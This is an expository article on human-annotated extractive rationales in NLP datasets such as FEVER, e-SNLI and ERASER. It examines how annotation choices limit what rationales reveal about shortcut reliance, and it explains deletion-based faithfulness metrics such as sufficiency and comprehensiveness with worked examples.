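# Do Extractive Rationales in NLP Datasets Show Evidence Use or Shortcut Dependence?

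## What is an extractive rationale, and what can it tell us about a model?

An extractive rationale is a subset of an input text, usually a few words or sentences, that a person or a program offers as the basis for a label. Many natural language processing (NLP) datasets include rationales that people marked alongside the correct labels. Researchers train models on these rationales and use them to judge models' explanations. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) describes a third use, which is finding out whether a model has learned a label for the right reasons or relies on shortcuts specific to its dataset.

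### A fact-checking example

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, published 185,445 short claims that annotators wrote and then, in a separate step, checked against Wikipedia. Each claim has one of three labels: supported, refuted, or not enough information. One claim reads "1997 was the year No Way Out was released." The document that goes with it begins by introducing No Way Out as the debut studio album of the rapper Puff Daddy. Its second sentence gives July 1, 1997 as the release date and names his record label, Bad Boy. The annotator marked the second sentence, and the label is "supported". (The album really came out on July 22, but the task asks only what the document supports, and the year is the same.)

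A model reads such a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so we can write a rationale as a mask, a row of zeros and ones with a 1 for every token in the rationale. The model here is a classifier. It takes the claim and the document, together called x, assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible label y, and predicts the label with the highest probability. For example, it might give 0.94 to "supported" and split the rest between the other two labels. The probability is more informative than the prediction because a change in the text can move it from 0.94 to 0.60 without changing the predicted label.

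Many of the classifiers in this literature are fine-tuned models, which have already learned general patterns from a large body of text and are then trained further on labelled examples of one task. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT on FEVER claims, each joined to its evidence.

Two scores recur throughout. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the predicted label matches the dataset's label. F1 can measure how far two selections of text agree, and researchers often use it to compare a human rationale with a model rationale, meaning one that a model or an explanation method selected. It combines precision P, the share of the model's selection that the annotator also marked, with recall R, the share of the annotator's marks that the model also selected:

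F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model selects the first and second sentences about No Way Out. Its sentence-level precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is about 0.67. A model that selects only the second sentence has an F1 of 1.

### Marked text, sufficient text, and the text a model depends on

In the example, the text that a person says justifies the label, the text that suffices for the label, and the text that the model's output depends on can all differ, though they are easy to confuse.

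A human rationale records what a person says justifies the label. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to imagine having only the selected sentences, and to ask whether these gave strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to disbelieve it. Their answers are judgements about a claim and a document, and involve no model. The rationale also records little of the person's reasoning. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, points out that marked evidence doesn't show how the evidence leads to the label. For the album, Tan writes out two steps that a mask leaves out: "It" refers to No Way Out, and the date modifies "released".

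Whether the marked text is sufficient is a separate question. Here it is not, because a reader who sees only the second sentence learns that some record came out in July 1997 but not which one. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, use this case as an example of a human rationale that leaves out necessary information, the album's title. Tan, discussing the same claim, lists both sentences as the evidence. The annotator may not have been careless, since FEVER's annotators could use the title of a Wikipedia page to work out what a pronoun referred to, and the dataset does not record when they did so. A claim can also have more than one sufficient text. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", Thorne and colleagues report that an expert annotator with no suggested time limit added 34 sentences of evidence, most of them film credits. A sentence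 about his starring in a comedy supports the claim about as well as one that calls him an actor.

A model's output depends, roughly, on the text that would change the output if someone changed it. That text could be the marked sentence, a single word in it, the wording of the claim, or something that no annotator would think of marking. Two models can return the same label for the album claim while depending on quite different words, even though the human rationale is the same for both. Evidence use concerns which text the model depends on, so a human rationale bears on it only indirectly.

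In the experimental literature, sufficiency usually measures how far the rationale alone reproduces the model's output, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output loses without the rationale. Both describe a model's behaviour. Sufficiency in this sense is easily confused with sufficiency for a human reader, but a text can give any competent reader enough to reach the answer and still not lead a model to it. Carton and colleagues give the example of a man who "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying down" on it in the other. An annotator reasonably marked the verbs as grounds for a contradiction, but a model that never learned that sitting excludes lying down will not find a contradiction in them. Carton and colleagues note that when a model's behaviour doesn't match a human rationale, the annotator may have missed something relevant, or the model may have made poor use of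 what the annotator marked.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers must distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, two terms already in use to describe this gap. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is persuasive but misrepresents the model's reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because the judge believes it shows how the model reached its prediction.

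Overlap with a human rationale measures plausibility. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets with human explanations, state that researchers use human marks to evaluate plausibility and not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. They also argue that the tests should not use correct labels, because explanations of wrong predictions should be as testable as explanations of right ones. In the album example, the annotator marked evidence for "supported". If a model answers "refuted", we cannot tell from the marked sentence what led it to that answer.

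A human rationale is neither faithful nor unfaithful in the ordinary sense, because the annotator made no claim about any model. When researchers apply faithfulness tests to human rationales, they measure whether a particular model depends on the text that a person marked, and the results can be useful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates what a model does and loses information, so for some inputs it will differ from the model's actual process. Since anyone who looks hard enough will find such an input, they consider it unproductive to keep refuting explanation methods by counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, for a region of inputs, or for a single input, and whether that is enough to be useful in practice. This approach suits the question of evidence use well, since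 a model can rely partly on the evidence and partly on something else. However, the proposal doesn't include a way to measure these degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg left that as a challenge to the field, which has not met it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

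Jacovi and Goldberg soon revised their earlier account. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they restate faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causes to the model. They also prefer "highlight" to "rationale", because they think "rationale" implies that a model has human-like intent. Both words are still used for the same thing, and "evidence" is also common in fact-checking.

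### Shortcuts and evidence use

Another FEVER claim reads "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." According to the marked sentence, he was the team's point guard for 13 seasons, and the label is "refuted". A model could reach that label by comparing the claim with the sentence, or from the words "did not" alone. Schuster and colleagues found that 83 percent of the occurrences of "did not" in FEVER's training claims were in refuted claims.

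The phrase "did not" can thus serve as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without justifying it. Relying on a shortcut fails when the correlation no longer holds. "Did not" is part of the claim's meaning, and a careful reader has to take it into account. The problem arises when a model predicts the label from the phrase without using the document.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to more challenging conditions. The intended solution works in both settings. When the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, both rules give mostly correct answers, so good accuracy doesn't show which one a model uses. There is still no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering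 Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use, based on failure when the data change, the lack of a causal link to the label, and fragility under adversarial changes to the input. They instead call one feature a shortcut relative to another if the model shows a stronger mistaken reliance on it, judging by pairs of examples on which the two features disagree. This definition fits the Lakers case, where we would look for a claim in which "did not" suggests one label and the document supports the other.

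Evidence use means that the model's output depends on the text that justifies the label, in the way the task intends. The definition includes the task's intent because a model can depend on the right sentence and still misuse it. It also excludes answers from memory. If the task is to check claims against documents, a language model that recalls the release year of No Way Out from its training, without using the document, is not using evidence even if its answer is correct.

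A model that is right for the wrong reason fails when the data change. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. Facts change as well. Schuster and colleagues cite the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to ever win a Wimbledon title, which was correct until she won one in July 2019. A fact-checker that does not read the updated page will keep accepting the claim.

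### Why overlap does not settle the matter

In the album example, the model that selected only the second sentence has an F1 of 1 against the human rationale. Even if its output really does depend on that sentence, the model may only be matching "1997" and "released" in the claim to the same words in the document. Such a model would still answer "supported" if the first sentence were replaced with one about a different record, even though the claim would no longer have any support. A model that reads the first sentence to find out what "It" refers to, and then the second for the date, uses the evidence properly but scores only 0.67.

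Overlap can also mislead when the annotator's choice was good. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a review in which the word "great" appears more than once and the annotator highlights one occurrence. That is a valid justification, but a model might rightfully use another occurrence. Such gaps are common in FEVER. When Thorne and colleagues compared ordinary annotators with experts who searched all of Wikipedia, the ordinary annotators' marks were nearly always good evidence (95 percent precision) but covered only 72 percent of what the experts found. A model that relies on a sentence from the missing 28 percent gets a lower overlap score even though its evidence is good. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used benchmark of datasets with human rationales, therefore measures agreement with people separately from reliance.

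The difficulty grows when the evidence spans several sentences. FEVER contains the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One sentence places the riots in Los Angeles County, another states that Los Angeles County is the most populous, and the claim needs both. A mask can select both sentences, but it cannot record that they work only together. Importance scores for single tokens have the same limitation. As Sun observes of this example, they leave out the link between a phrase in the claim and its counterpart in the evidence. Many faithfulness tests rest on a related assumption, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify but do not endorse, and which is false for the riots claim.

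A model could select the same two sentences as the human rationale and still base its answer only on the one about the county, which repeats the claim's phrase "the most populous county in the USA" word for word. The mask would be the same whether the model used one sentence or both. To find out which it used, someone has to change the text, for instance by moving the riots to another county, and check whether the probability of "supported" falls.

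## How did annotators produce the rationales, and what do they leave out?

The content of a human rationale depends on what researchers asked annotators to do, and researchers often collected rationales for purposes other than testing models. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted to train classifiers on fewer labelled examples. Marking rationales roughly doubled the time per document for three of their four annotators, although the researchers had reasoned that it should take little extra work because anyone who labels a document has already found reasons for the label while reading it.

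### Movie reviews

Zaidan and colleagues worked with 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the three researchers marked phrases in 1,800 of them that supported the label each review already had, an average of 8.55 phrases per review. Under the guidelines, annotators were to mark enough phrases to give convincing support, but were told, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." They could skim a plot summary even if they missed a phrase there. Annotators may therefore have left good evidence unmarked because they saw no need to add it.

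Four annotators marked the same sample of reviews, and their individual averages ranged from 5 to 11 phrases per review. The annotator who marked the fewest phrases overlapped with someone else on 91 percent of them, but marked only 40 percent of what the most thorough annotator did. These annotators therefore mostly agreed about what counts as evidence but disagreed about how much of it to mark, though the measure is generous because one shared word counts as overlap. A few phrases were used to support opposite labels. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a positive label, and another marked part of it as a reason for a negative one.

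Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, collected marks on 100 reviews from each of six more people and found it useful to model each person's marking style separately. Some people might prefer one long mark to several short ones, or extend a mark to the end of a phrase. They also suspected that an annotator marks most of the evidence when a review contains little of it but only the strongest when there is plenty, which would make the marks least complete for the reviews with the most evidence.

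The unmarked text also mattered for learning. When Zaidan and colleagues deleted the marked phrases from the training reviews, a classifier based on single words became less accurate. It was even less accurate when they kept only the marked phrases, although this removed far more text.

### The seven datasets in ERASER

The movie reviews are one of seven datasets that DeYoung and colleagues converted to a common format for ERASER. The table gives the average document length in tokens and, as a measure of agreement between annotators, Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects the observed rate of agreement, p_o, for the rate expected by chance, p_e:

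κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Task | Unit marked | Length | All evidence marked? | Kappa (documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a medical trial report that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome? | Span | 4,761 | Only in a subset of validation and test items | Not measured |
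| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles | Passage | 3,583 | Only in a subset of test items | 0.618 (199) |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | Span | 774 | Only in the test set and part of the validation set | 0.712 (96) |
| FEVER | Does the text support or refute a claim? | Sentence | 327 | More or less | 0.854 (24) |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a paragraph true? | Sentence | 303 | More or less | 0.728 (99) |
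| CoS-E | Multiple-choice questions that need common sense | Span | 28 | More or less | 0.619 (100) |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail, contradict or leave open another? | Word | 16 | More or less | 0.743 (9,807) |

The kappas are hard to compare. For BoolQ, the movie reviews and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority. That majority includes the annotator's own marks, which raises the score. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of their team marked a sample again and compared the result with the existing rationales. FEVER's kappa is the highest, but it comes from only 24 documents. The kappa for the movie reviews measures agreement among people whom DeYoung and colleagues hired to mark all the evidence, so it is weak evidence about the original marks. Evidence Inference has no kappa because only one medical professional marked each document exhaustively.

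Some of these rationales were adapted from material collected for other purposes. BoolQ pairs yes/no questions with Wikipedia passages, but its creators did not keep the full articles. DeYoung and colleagues searched a later copy of Wikipedia for the closest match to each passage and used that match as the rationale. These rationales average 110 tokens, and much of that text may be irrelevant to the answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a similar reuse of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), for which workers had rated the sentiment of individual phrases from film reviews. Researchers later merged the phrases whose rating matched the whole text's and treated them as its rationale, although nobody had judged which phrases justified the label.

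Kamp and colleagues made two new rationale datasets this way in 2025. For one, they took sentences in which earlier annotators had tagged the names of people, organisations and places, and had models predict, for instance, whether a sentence mentions a person. The tagged names serve as the rationale. The other dataset uses tags for grammatical phrases in the same way. The tags should cover all the evidence for such simple tasks, which rationales for film reviews or medical articles rarely do.

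### Enough evidence, or all of it

Wiegreffe and Marasović find that typical instructions require rationales to be short and sufficient, but not to include all the evidence. They give the example of a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste any more words on it. The two-word phrase is enough for a negative label. If someone deletes it, the refusal still shows that the reviewer disliked the film. A model that reads the review properly could therefore keep its prediction, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the phrase.

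Annotators can leave out much of the evidence. In ERASER's validation data, the original marks cover 7.5 percent of the text of a movie review, while exhaustive marks cover 19.1 percent in a set of 50 reviews. For Evidence Inference, the share rises from 1.4 to 4.5 percent with exhaustive marking. The medical professionals needed an average of 31 minutes per article to mark exhaustively, which helps explain why DeYoung and colleagues have exhaustive marks for only part of their data.

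Even the rationales that the table lists as "more or less" complete may have gaps. Carton and colleagues do not expect FEVER's rationales to be complete, and ordinary annotators did miss evidence, as described earlier. Both groups of researchers treat e-SNLI as complete. Yet when Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues created the dataset (*e-SNLI*, 2018), they accepted an explanation of a contradictory or neutral pair if it stated at least one of the relevant elements. For entailment, they required annotators to justify every part of the second sentence that did not appear in the first. In a manual check, they scored almost 20 percent of the entailment explanations as errors, partly because annotators often gave only one of several reasons. The check covered written explanations, but annotators had to build those from the words they marked, so the marks probably have similar gaps.

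### Rules that require certain marks

Each item in e-SNLI consists of a premise and a hypothesis. If the premise makes the hypothesis true, the label is entailment. If it makes the hypothesis false, the label is contradiction, and if it does neither, the label is neutral. Annotators saw the label, marked the words they considered essential to it, and then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of those words. Camburu and colleagues set different rules for each label:

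- For entailment, annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the hypothesis, and Camburu's later thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), adds that they had to mark at least one.

The rules helped annotators keep the two sentences apart and allowed the researchers to reject careless work. They also mean that the position of a mark partly reflects the label. The marks for a neutral pair can never be sufficient for a human reader to identify the label, because they leave out the whole premise. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite a pair with the premise "A shirtless man wearing white shorts." The hypothesis has a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk, and the marked words are "man" and "running on the sidewalk". The rule for neutral pairs also confines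 the marks to the hypothesis, where known shortcuts occur. Camburu and colleagues note that certain words there, such as "friends" and "old", appear very often in neutral pairs.

Annotators were also told to concentrate on the less obvious words and to skip those that the two sentences share. For the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck", this favours marking "leans over" and "touching" rather than "man" and "truck". This makes sense for an explanation, since a reader can see the repeated words anyway. But a model has to check that both sentences refer to the same man and truck, and it may depend on the words that annotators skipped. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) treats the marked words as those a plausible explanation should emphasise. By that standard, an explanation that correctly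 shows a model's use of the repeated words loses plausibility because annotators were told to skip them.

### Words, sentences and combined marks

Annotators marked single words in e-SNLI, and each mark averages fewer than two tokens, so a rationale is often a few disconnected words without the grammar that relates them. In FEVER they marked whole sentences, which keep their grammar but average about 31 tokens, and the annotator may have needed only a few of those. If deleting a marked sentence changes a model's output, the cause could be the loss of the fact that justifies the label or of an incidental word beside it.

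When several people mark the same text, researchers must also decide how to combine their marks. HateXplain contains texts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, with up to three sets of marks for each text. Kamp and colleagues made two versions, one with the union (every token that at least one annotator marked) and one with the intersection (only the tokens that all of them marked). If three people each mark a different insult in the same text, the union contains all three insults and the intersection is empty, even though everyone found good evidence. The union is more complete, but it keeps any careless mark. It could even keep the marks of someone who chose a different label, as happened with the film that had numerous flaws.

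### Labels that rest on an absence

Some labels are correct because something is missing from the text. Carton and colleagues use WikiAttack, a set of comments by Wikipedia editors in which annotators marked every personal attack. Rationales cover about 35 percent of the tokens in comments labeled "personal attack" and less than 5 percent in the others. The whole comment justifies the label "no attack", since a reader has to go through all of it to be sure, but the rationale is usually empty because there was nothing to mark. Deleting an empty rationale leaves the text unchanged, so the model's prediction stays the same whatever evidence it uses.

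The same difficulty affects e-SNLI's neutral pairs, in which the premise lacks the information needed to tell whether the hypothesis is true. Annotators marked about 16 percent of the tokens in these pairs, compared with nearly 40 percent in entailment pairs. In FEVER, claims labeled "not enough information" have no marked evidence, and DeYoung and colleagues removed them from ERASER.

### FEVER: alternative evidence

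FEVER's annotators wrote claims from single Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating them, replacing a detail or making them more specific. In early trials, Thorne and colleagues found that most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so they redesigned the interface to discourage this. The association between "did not" and the refuted label, described earlier, suggests the redesign did not fully solve the problem.

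In FEVER's labelling stage, annotators read the introduction of a Wikipedia page and looked for sentences that supported or refuted the claim. If one sentence was enough, they recorded it and kept looking for others. If it was not, they added only the sentences needed to complete the evidence. FEVER can therefore record several alternative sets of evidence for one claim, each meant to be enough alone. More than one sentence was appropriate evidence for 32 percent of the claims.

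Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, use the claim that the actress Joan Crawford had four marriages as an example. One sentence on her page reads "Crawford married four times." The next says that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death. Either sentence supports the claim, although the second requires the reader to add three and one. A model that uses evidence properly should still answer "supported" without the first sentence.

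Annotators sometimes misjudged how much evidence a claim needed. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples and found only four with a wrong label. Most of the other errors were correct labels with insufficient evidence. Their guidelines also contain a doubtful example, which presents the opening sentence of George Washington's page as complete support for the claim that he was a soldier born in 1732. The sentence as printed in the guidelines gives no year of birth.

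In the original FEVER, about 17 percent of the claims needed several sentences together, and 12 percent needed sentences from more than one page, like the claim about the Rodney King riots. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues dropped claims with support in more than one document. Glockner and colleagues count 96,702 of the 97,957 claims in the resulting training set, or 98.7 percent, as needing only one sentence. Results on ERASER's version of FEVER therefore apply almost entirely to evidence from a single snippet.

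### MultiRC: evidence that works only together

MultiRC has the opposite design. Each question has one rationale, which always contains at least two sentences. Of the 24,029 training items in ERASER, 17,345 need two sentences, 5,134 need three and nearly all the rest need four. Glockner and colleagues cite the question "What are we seeing when we see lightning?" and the correct answer "The discharge of electrons". The rationale is "Eventually the electrons are discharged" and "This is what we see as lightning." Deleting either sentence should remove the justification for the answer, because only the first mentions electrons and only the second mentions lightning.

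A question has about five possible answers, any number of which may be correct. DeYoung and colleagues turned each answer into a separate item labeled "true" or "false" and attached the question's rationale to all of them. If "burning gas" were a wrong answer to the lightning question, its rationale would be the same two sentences. They show what lightning is, but a reader can confidently reject "burning gas" only if nothing else in the paragraph makes it true. The marks therefore leave out part of the justification for false answers, much as they do for "no attack".

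In *Looking Beyond the Surface*, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) asked workers to write questions that no single sentence of a paragraph could answer, and to list the sentences each question required. These lists are the rationales, and they were used to check the questions. Other workers saw a question with just one of its listed sentences and judged whether they could answer it. At least three people judged each pairing, and nobody saw two sentences from the same paragraph. Khashabi and colleagues dropped any question that a majority judged answerable from one listed sentence. Of 9,872 questions, 5,825 entered the multi-sentence dataset. These require 2.4 sentences on average, and the sentences are often not adjacent.

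This check was much stricter than an instruction alone. When Khashabi and colleagues tried a similar check on about 60 supposedly multi-sentence questions from an older dataset, MCTest, people could answer about half from a single sentence. For MultiRC, however, they tested only the sentences that the question's writer had listed, rather than every sentence in the paragraph as they had for MCTest, so they could have missed an unlisted sentence that answers the question on its own.

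They also ran the check before other workers wrote the full sets of answers, so it shows only that people could not answer an open question from one of the listed sentences. A model in ERASER has an easier task, because it sees a proposed answer and only has to decide whether it is true. One sentence that shares a few words with the proposed answer might be enough for that.

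## How do deletion tests measure reliance, and when do they mislead?

A deletion test compares a model's output before and after a researcher removes part of the text. If the output changes a lot, the model probably relied on the removed part. But the output may also change because the deletion left a gap in the text. And if the model did rely on the removed part, its output may still barely change because the remaining text contains the same information. Much of the work on deletion tests tries to separate these possibilities.

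### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues built two such scores into ERASER. Let x be the input, r the rationale, x∖r the input without the rationale, and ŷ the label that the model predicts from the full input. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x∖r)

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r)

Both scores track the probability of ŷ, even if the model would predict another label from the shortened text. Neither score uses the correct label. Suppose a model gives "supported" a probability of 0.90 from the full text, 0.85 from the rationale alone, and 0.40 from the text without the rationale. The sufficiency drop is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and the comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The rationale alone supports the prediction almost as well as the full text does, and the rest of the text supports it much less. Either score can also be negative, which means that the model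 gave ŷ a higher probability after text was removed.

Many explanation methods give every token an importance score instead of selecting a rationale, so someone has to decide how many of the top tokens to count. One option is to take as many as the average human rationale in the dataset contains. For their published comparison of methods, DeYoung and colleagues instead averaged over five cut-offs, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens:

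average comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σ [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x∖r_k)], for k = 0 to |B|

Here |B| is the number of cut-offs, and r_k contains all the tokens up to the k-th cut-off. For a review of 200 tokens, the model receives versions with 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 tokens removed. The printed formula also includes k = 0, where no tokens are removed and the difference is zero. Five cut-offs therefore give six terms, so even a perfect ranking cannot score above 5/6, or about 0.83. The average for sufficiency has the same form, except that the model receives only the top tokens.

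### One name, several scales

DeYoung and colleagues report sufficiency as a drop, so a low value is good. Carton and colleagues set negative drops to zero and subtract the result from 1, so a high value is good:

reversed sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r))

A reader who confuses the two scales will draw the opposite conclusion. For the claim about No Way Out, where the annotator marked only the second sentence, Carton and colleagues report a sufficiency of 0.005. On ERASER's scale, this would be almost perfect. On their reversed scale, it means that the model's probability fell by 0.995 without the sentence that names the album.

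Recent papers have not settled on a convention, so a score means little without its formula. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) marks higher sufficiency as better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores how much of a generated text is preserved after the removal, so even a low comprehensiveness score is good. Sun counts how often the predicted label changes and ignores changes in probability that leave the label the same. The cut-offs vary too. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which applies ERASER's scores to large language models, uses the top 10 to 50 percent of tokens. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent.

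### Normalising against an empty input

A raw score also depends on what the model predicts for an empty input. One comment in WikiAttack says "makes sense . have a good one ." Its human rationale is empty because the comment attacks nobody. The model that Carton and colleagues tested is so biased towards "no attack" that it predicts this label even for an empty input. The empty rationale therefore has a reversed sufficiency of 0.971, while its comprehensiveness is 0.

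To correct for this, Carton and colleagues calculate a null difference, which is how far the full text raises the probability of ŷ above its value for an empty input, ∅. In terms of the drops defined above, their normalised scores are:

null difference = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | ∅))

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency drop / null difference

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

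They then limit both results to between 0 and 1. If the model in the earlier example gives "supported" a probability of 0.35 for an empty input, the null difference is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.05/0.55, or about 0.91, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.50/0.55, also about 0.91. The two scores match because adding the rationale to an empty input raises the probability by 0.50, and removing it from the full text lowers it by the same amount. For the friendly WikiAttack comment, normalised sufficiency is 0 because the rationale is no better than an empty input.

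The same example looks different on each scale. The last row assumes only two labels, so a probability of 0.40 changes the prediction.

| Version of the scores | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Drops, as in ERASER | 0.05 (low is good) | 0.50 (high is good) |
| Reversed sufficiency | 0.95 (high is good) | 0.50 (high is good) |
| Normalised | 0.91 (high is good) | 0.91 (high is good) |
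| Label kept or changed, at one cut-off | 1 (high is good) | 1 (high is good) |

Normalisation is unstable when the null difference is small. If the probabilities for the full and empty inputs were 0.90 and 0.88, a sufficiency drop of only 0.01 would halve the normalised score. If the two probabilities were equal, the score would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

In tasks with a claim or question, the result of a deletion test also depends on whether the empty input keeps that claim or question. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, always keep it and delete only from the document. If a model predicts "refuted" from the words "did not" in the claim, deleting document text doesn't change its output. Its sufficiency drop is then zero for any rationale, which looks like a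 perfect score. Testing the model on the claim with no document would show that it doesn't rely on the document.

### Agreement and reliance in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues used these scores to compare attention, gradients and LIME as ways of explaining the same classifier. The classifier merges the representations of all the tokens into one, and the attention weights determine each token's share. By then, each representation already contains information from the surrounding tokens, so a high weight on a word does not show that the word itself mattered. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a token. LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals, deletes different words from many copies of the text, records the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple model to the results, with a weight for each word.

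The table shows each method's agreement with the human rationale and its average comprehensiveness. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, which approaches 1 when the marked tokens rank above the unmarked ones. The last column shows the results for random importance scores.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.244 / 0.036 | 0.224 / 0.077 | 0.208 / 0.213 | 0.186 / 0.029 |
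| Movie Reviews | 0.417 / 0.129 | 0.385 / 0.142 | 0.280 / 0.187 | 0.259 / 0.058 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 / 0.080 | 0.585 / 0.124 | 0.544 / 0.223 | 0.594 / 0.072 |
| FEVER | 0.235 / 0.037 | 0.232 / 0.059 | 0.291 / 0.212 | 0.244 / 0.034 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 / 0.105 | 0.416 / 0.180 | 0.513 / 0.437 | 0.357 / 0.081 |

On MultiRC, attention matches the human marks better than LIME does, but deleting attention's top-ranked tokens affects the model only slightly more than deleting random ones. Deleting LIME's top tokens has about six times the effect. The movie reviews and CoS-E show the same reversal. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME leads on both measures. Agreement with the human marks therefore sometimes goes together with reliance, but it is a poor guide to it.

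The gap between agreement and comprehensiveness is largest in Evidence Inference, where attention gets 0.506 for agreement (random scores get 0.014) but −0.002 for comprehensiveness. However, that classifier performed poorly on its task, and no method scored above 0.046 for comprehensiveness, so there may have been little reliance to measure.

LIME may have an advantage here, because it derives its weights from texts with words deleted and the test also deletes words. On MultiRC, its sufficiency score (the average drop in confidence) is −0.079, so the model was more confident on average when it read only LIME's top tokens than when it read the whole paragraph. This is strange, because people would not normally become surer of an answer by reading fragments of the evidence for it.

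### Testing an explanation and testing a model

The formulas are the same for model and human rationales, but the results mean different things. When LIME selects the words, low comprehensiveness is evidence against LIME's explanation, because the model must have based its output on something, and another method might find it. When an annotator selects the words, low comprehensiveness suggests that the model does not rely on them, provided the test works as intended.

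Both scores are needed to measure reliance. In the e-SNLI pair about the man on a couch, the annotator marked "sits" and "laying". Carton and colleagues report a reversed sufficiency of 0.002 for these words, which alone would suggest that the model ignored them. But their comprehensiveness is 0.999, so the model's confidence disappears without them. The model depends on the marked verbs and also needs some of the words around them. Carton and colleagues found that human rationales often score poorly on one measure or the other, for reasons that vary with the model and the dataset.

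Human rationales have an advantage as a test because annotators choose them without seeing the model, so they can't have been selected for their scores. Model rationales can be selected this way. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) mask the top words according to several explanation methods and keep whichever rationale changes the output most. Their rationales were significantly more comprehensive than those of any single method on all four datasets, but this was almost guaranteed because comprehensiveness measures nearly the same property they selected for. The rationales were also significantly more sufficient in 18 of 24 comparisons, which is more informative.

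Hase and colleagues searched directly for rationales with high scores. Their simplest search tries many random rationales for a text and keeps the one that scores best. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. The search uses no theory of how the model works, so a rationale can score well simply because many were tried.

### Redundant evidence

A low comprehensiveness score is ambiguous when a text repeats its evidence, as in the review that was still hostile without the words "extraordinarily horrendous". *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great . I really liked it ." If masking "great" leaves the output the same, the model may have ignored the word, or it may have used it and then relied on "liked" once "great" was masked. Carton and colleagues report a reversed sufficiency of 1.0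 and a comprehensiveness of 0.001 for a WikiAttack comment with two insults, only one of which the annotator marked. The model could recognise the attack from either insult, so the low comprehensiveness doesn't show that it ignored the marked one.

We would expect high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness both when the evidence is redundant and when the model predicts the same label for an empty input. We need the null difference to tell these two cases apart.

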